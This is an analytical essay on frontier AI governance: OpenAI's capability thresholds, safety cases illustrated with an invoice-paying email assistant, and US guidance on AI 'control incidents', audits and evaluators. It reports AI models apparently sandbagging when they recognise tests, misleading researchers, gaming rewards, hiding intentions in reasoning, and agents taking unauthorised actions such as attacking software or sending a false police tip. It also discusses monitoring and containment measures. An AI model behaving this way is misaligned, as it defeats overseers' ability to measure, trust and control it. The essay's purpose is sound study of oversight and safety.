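The Hugging Face breach exposed a more serious gap in OpenAI's framework. At the time, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. For models rated High, the framework requires safeguards before deployment. This does little to control a model that nobody plans to deploy, such as the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not then monitor all training and other uses of models with tools.

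### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI runs most of the tests, rates its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what safeguards a model needs, consists of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't define that standard with a number outsiders could check.

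*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that AI could greatly help human hackers before it automates their work, and finds it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse have to provide. The criticism of the thresholds is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI has applied both levels cautiously, but the required level of assurance is still very unclear.

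If a model recognises a test and holds back, the results could mislead even an honest developer. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Its scores on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability fell slightly, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. OpenAI and the outside evaluator used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement. But a threshold is useful only if models show their full ability in tests, and developers can no longer assume that they do.

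### Nothing above Critical

The framework has no level above Critical that would trigger stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable. In an OpenAI test based on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. If criminals attempted similar tasks equally often with either model, the share of attempts that gets past the safeguards would have to be about two-fifths lower for GPT-6.2 Astra to keep the number of successful attacks the same. In early tests, however, the new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust what they refuse.

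The size of the improvement is uncertain, since Irregular's results show none, as Mowshowitz notes. It is clearer that this skill has become cheaper, because GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts in OpenAI's test at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per unit of text. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* makes a related criticism. Two weeks before it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI offered its most capable cybersecurity model only to approved security teams, saying it was too risky for general release, and then put models with comparable capabilities on open sale. The criticism overlooks the difference between what a model can do and what it will do for an ordinary customer. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 has stricter default limits and is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. But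 the public's protection then depends on those limits holding against determined attackers, who will keep testing them.

### Thresholds and everyday trust

Thresholds were designed mainly around what criminals could do with a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, describes cyberattack risk largely as the risk that a model makes attacks easier for malicious people or more damaging. Since July, OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models have also covered unauthorised actions by the model itself. The High level for self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to reach, raises similar concerns. In its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and that this could look like ordinary work.

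These additions concern severe harm, which is much rarer than most failures an operator will see. A model far below the High threshold could still edit the email assistant's list of approved accounts, pay a supplier twice or report work it hadn't done. A low rating for hacking skill would therefore be no reason to trust the assistant with the company's bank account.

OpenAI said in August that it would extend the framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The posts published on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include a new system for tracking and stopping AI workloads but no revised framework. On 17 November, OpenAI still rated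 GPT-6.2 against the High and Critical thresholds. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI already makes release depend on whether a model stays within its authority, but the company has not published a threshold for this.

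## Safety cases, audits and government guidance

A capability threshold marks when a model needs stronger safeguards, but does not show whether those safeguards are strong enough. Some developers now try to show this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did.

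A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. Good test results are only evidence, so someone still has to explain why they make it acceptable to give the system a particular job.

### A safety case for the email assistant

Suppose a company wants its email assistant to pay about 2,600 invoices a year without asking anyone. The top claim might be that the assistant's wrong payments will cost the company no more than £5,000 over the next year. This claim doesn't cover other harms, such as leaked files, which would need a case of their own. It depends on four sub-claims:

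| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can pay only accounts on the approved list | The bank enforces the list; trial payments to other accounts fail; the assistant's login can't edit the list | A tool or permission that lets the assistant change the list |
| It can pay at most £500 at a time and £2,000 a day | The bank enforces both limits; trial payments above them fail | Higher limits, or access to a second payment service |
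| It rarely pays wrongly by mistake | It made no wrong payments in a test on last year's 2,600 invoices | A new model, new instructions or unfamiliar kinds of invoice |
| Somebody notices a run of wrong payments the same day and suspends the assistant | The accountant checks payments every evening, and caught all 20 false ones that testers planted | The accountant leaves, or has too many payments to check |

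The argument allows for both mistakes and an attack. If next year's invoices resemble last year's and errors are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant makes fewer than one wrong payment in about 870. At that rate it would make about three wrong payments a year, costing up to £1,500. A hijacked assistant could send another £2,000 to a dishonest supplier on the list before the accountant suspended it. These losses total £3,500, which leaves room for three more mistakes.

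The accountant's check is the weakest safeguard. An accountant who catches all 20 false payments in a test could still be missing up to 14% of false payments overall, and may have been unusually alert during the test. If nobody checked for a working week, a hijacked assistant could pay out £10,000, twice the limit in the top claim. The company could ask the bank to block the assistant's payments each morning until somebody has signed off the previous day's.

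Writing the safety case this way also shows which tests the company must repeat after a change. If the company switches to a new model, the results of its test on old invoices are no longer valid, but the bank's limits still apply. The company could therefore lower the daily limit while it reruns the test.

### Cases for models

Published proposals mostly concern models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a system whose developer trains it by having AI systems argue against each other. The developer must defend four claims:

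1. Training has come close to a stable equilibrium.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. The error rate will not drift above a limit, ε, as training continues during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

The fourth claim depends on what the system can do. An assistant that drafts replies and one that makes payments could each make a mistake once in 870 tasks, but only the second one's mistakes would lose money directly. A model's developer can't establish this claim for an agent without knowing its tools and permissions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, says that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough, but it leaves out companies that build products on them.

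### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 would apply much earlier, before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*, OpenAI recommends removing faults that let models earn rewards by cheating, and tracking whether models can tell when they are being tested. It also advises developers not to show automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training is less likely to teach the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. Finally, it recommends keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can rewrite.

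If nobody answered an urgent alert in time, the run would pause. An automatic pause would not have prevented the mistake before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's responders answered an alert but let the run continue.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review each safety case. Someone outside the group that wrote the case would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case. OpenAI would also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidated the case.

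The September guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI later suggested that all leading developers should have to show adequate safeguards at shared thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't specify where the threshold would be or how a model would pass.

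### Confirmation bias and unknown failures

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and overlook evidence against it. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved in the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A company could easily make the same assumption about an AI assistant that has worked well for six months. A dissenting report is a good remedy, though a colleague who depends on the same managers may be reluctant to argue strongly.

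A safety case can also leave out failures nobody has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's guidelines far better than current practice but worries about their approach of listing known risks and addressing each one. If the listed failures made up 80% of the real risk, perfect safeguards against them would still leave the other 20%. He doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

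This objection is strongest against safety cases that try to rule out every cause of harm. The bank's £2,000 daily limit applies whether a wrong payment comes from a hostile email, a misread invoice or something nobody predicted. Claims about what an agent can affect are therefore safer to rely on than claims about how it will behave. But few harms have as clear a limit as the loss of money from a bank account.

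Mowshowitz also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This is sensible, because developers can learn about an agent's tendencies from blocked attempts before another attempt succeeds.

### The US guidance on control incidents

In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on what to do when these arguments fail, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI. A recent executive order told agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

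The guidance defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or to keep people in control. These limits can be implicit. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 had no instruction to leave strangers' software alone, but its attack on an open-source project would probably still count as an incident.

The guidance's definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker. If an email assistant deletes 5,000 messages to free up space, that could be a control incident. If it forwards the payroll file by following instructions in a hostile email, the guidance treats the action as instructed. National Law Review explains that a system or its data is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

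The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After an injection, the operator needs to close the route the attacker used. After a control incident, the operator may need to pause every agent running the same model, because the others might do the same thing. But an operator who finds that the payroll file has gone may not know which kind of incident it is until somebody examines what the assistant read. In either case, the operator should therefore first stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and keep the records.

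The ten practices fall into five stages:

- Prepare: give agents only the access they need, test ways to stop them quickly, and have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts.
- Detect: monitor the model, harness, computer and network, keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and plant "canaries", which reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits.
- Respond: shut down affected agents, pause similar ones, and preserve the evidence, including tool calls that the harness blocked.
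- Recover: rebuild from trusted copies, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- Report: notify affected parties, meet legal duties, and share what happened with the government and, where appropriate, the public.

NIST, NSA and CISA expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so a safety case for training should assume that at least one control will fail. The agencies also advise operators to test their controls with AI attacks only where the AI could not harm critical systems if it went beyond the scope of the test, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

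Some of the advice seems to respond directly to that summer's failures. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had relied on one of the models involved, and the agencies want investigators to check important facts themselves and with models from a different family. The practices are plausible and draw on established incident response, but nobody has yet measured how many control incidents they prevent.

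### Whether the guidance neglects victims

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises this focus. The article counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by four developers' agents between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. None of the victims it lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

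The article also argues that the guidance omits identity from the layers it recommends monitoring. A deployed agent acts through credentials, and the systems that accept those credentials keep records that the agent doesn't write. For example, a bank's payment log is better evidence of what the email assistant paid than the assistant's own account.

The author is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, so the demand for more monitoring deserves some caution. The guidance does consider victims, asking developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not the final target. But developers can do this only once they know about the compromise. According to the article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Advice for organisations that might be hit without warning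 would fill a gap.

### Incidents after deployment

NIST's Internal Report 8621, which covers more than training, summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. Nelson's slides for the event, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describe AI as a possible target of an incident, or as a means of deception for an attacker or a defender. A control incident adds another role, in which the AI itself acts outside its permitted limits.

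ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes several ways existing methods fall short. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can act through many connected services. If the email assistant runs on a supplier's servers and holds a key to the company's bank account, the company can stop a payment by withdrawing the key, but not by switching off the office network. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same agent can act differently under similar conditions.

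NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other harmful actions. The second part would be more relevant when an assistant pays the wrong supplier and no attacker is involved. The workshop collected experts' opinions rather than measurements, so it is better evidence of which problems responders worry about than of how often those problems occur.

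### What outside checks can establish

In red-teaming, testers attack a system as an adversary would. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers who find none may have missed some in the time they had. Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. If one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easiest flaws.

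An independent audit usually checks whether a company follows stated rules. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a developer skipped a required test or ignored a veto, failures that red-teamers might never see. But a company can pass an audit even if the rules are weak, and its models may change several times before the next annual audit.

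Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can examine a model while it is still being trained. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers could support or undermine the main sub-claims in a safety case for the model.

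Mowshowitz approves of the evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower scope than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence. Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as an audit would.

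OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Signing it is therefore little evidence that a company's agents are secure or trustworthy, though an auditor's published findings could provide more.

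A certificate confirms that a product or organisation met a published standard when somebody examined it. OpenAI lists ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, among the standards that inform its governance framework. A company could meet that standard without anyone testing whether its email assistant resists malicious invoices. A certificate for an agent would need to specify the model, tools and permissions, and expire when any of them changes. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. A body run by developers would need outside scrutiny to set demanding standards.

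### Binding rules and voluntary ones

OpenAI's governance framework addresses binding rules for frontier models, as defined in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and for "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. The EU act also regulates whole systems in certain high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but its list of those uses does not include paying a company's invoices. The guidance that deals most directly with agents is voluntary.

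| Rule or check | Binding? | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| California's act and the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | Yes | The model and its developer |
| White House accord | No | The company's controls |
| OpenAI's safety cases and embedded evaluators | No law requires them | The model, and safeguards around its training and internal use |
| October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Agents in training and testing, including the harness and network |
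| NIST's identity tenets and AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Agents in use |

NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to produce voluntary standards for secure agents that can work together. Operators could eventually test finished agents against these standards, but today they have to choose most of the criteria themselves.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. National Law Review expects courts and others to use the October practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the practices' definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Existing duties to report cybersecurity incidents continue to apply, whatever the agent's role.

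A contract can bind a supplier where no regulation does. Participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents. The company with the email assistant should also ask for notice before its supplier changes the model or adds a tool, because either change could invalidate part of its safety case without the company noticing.
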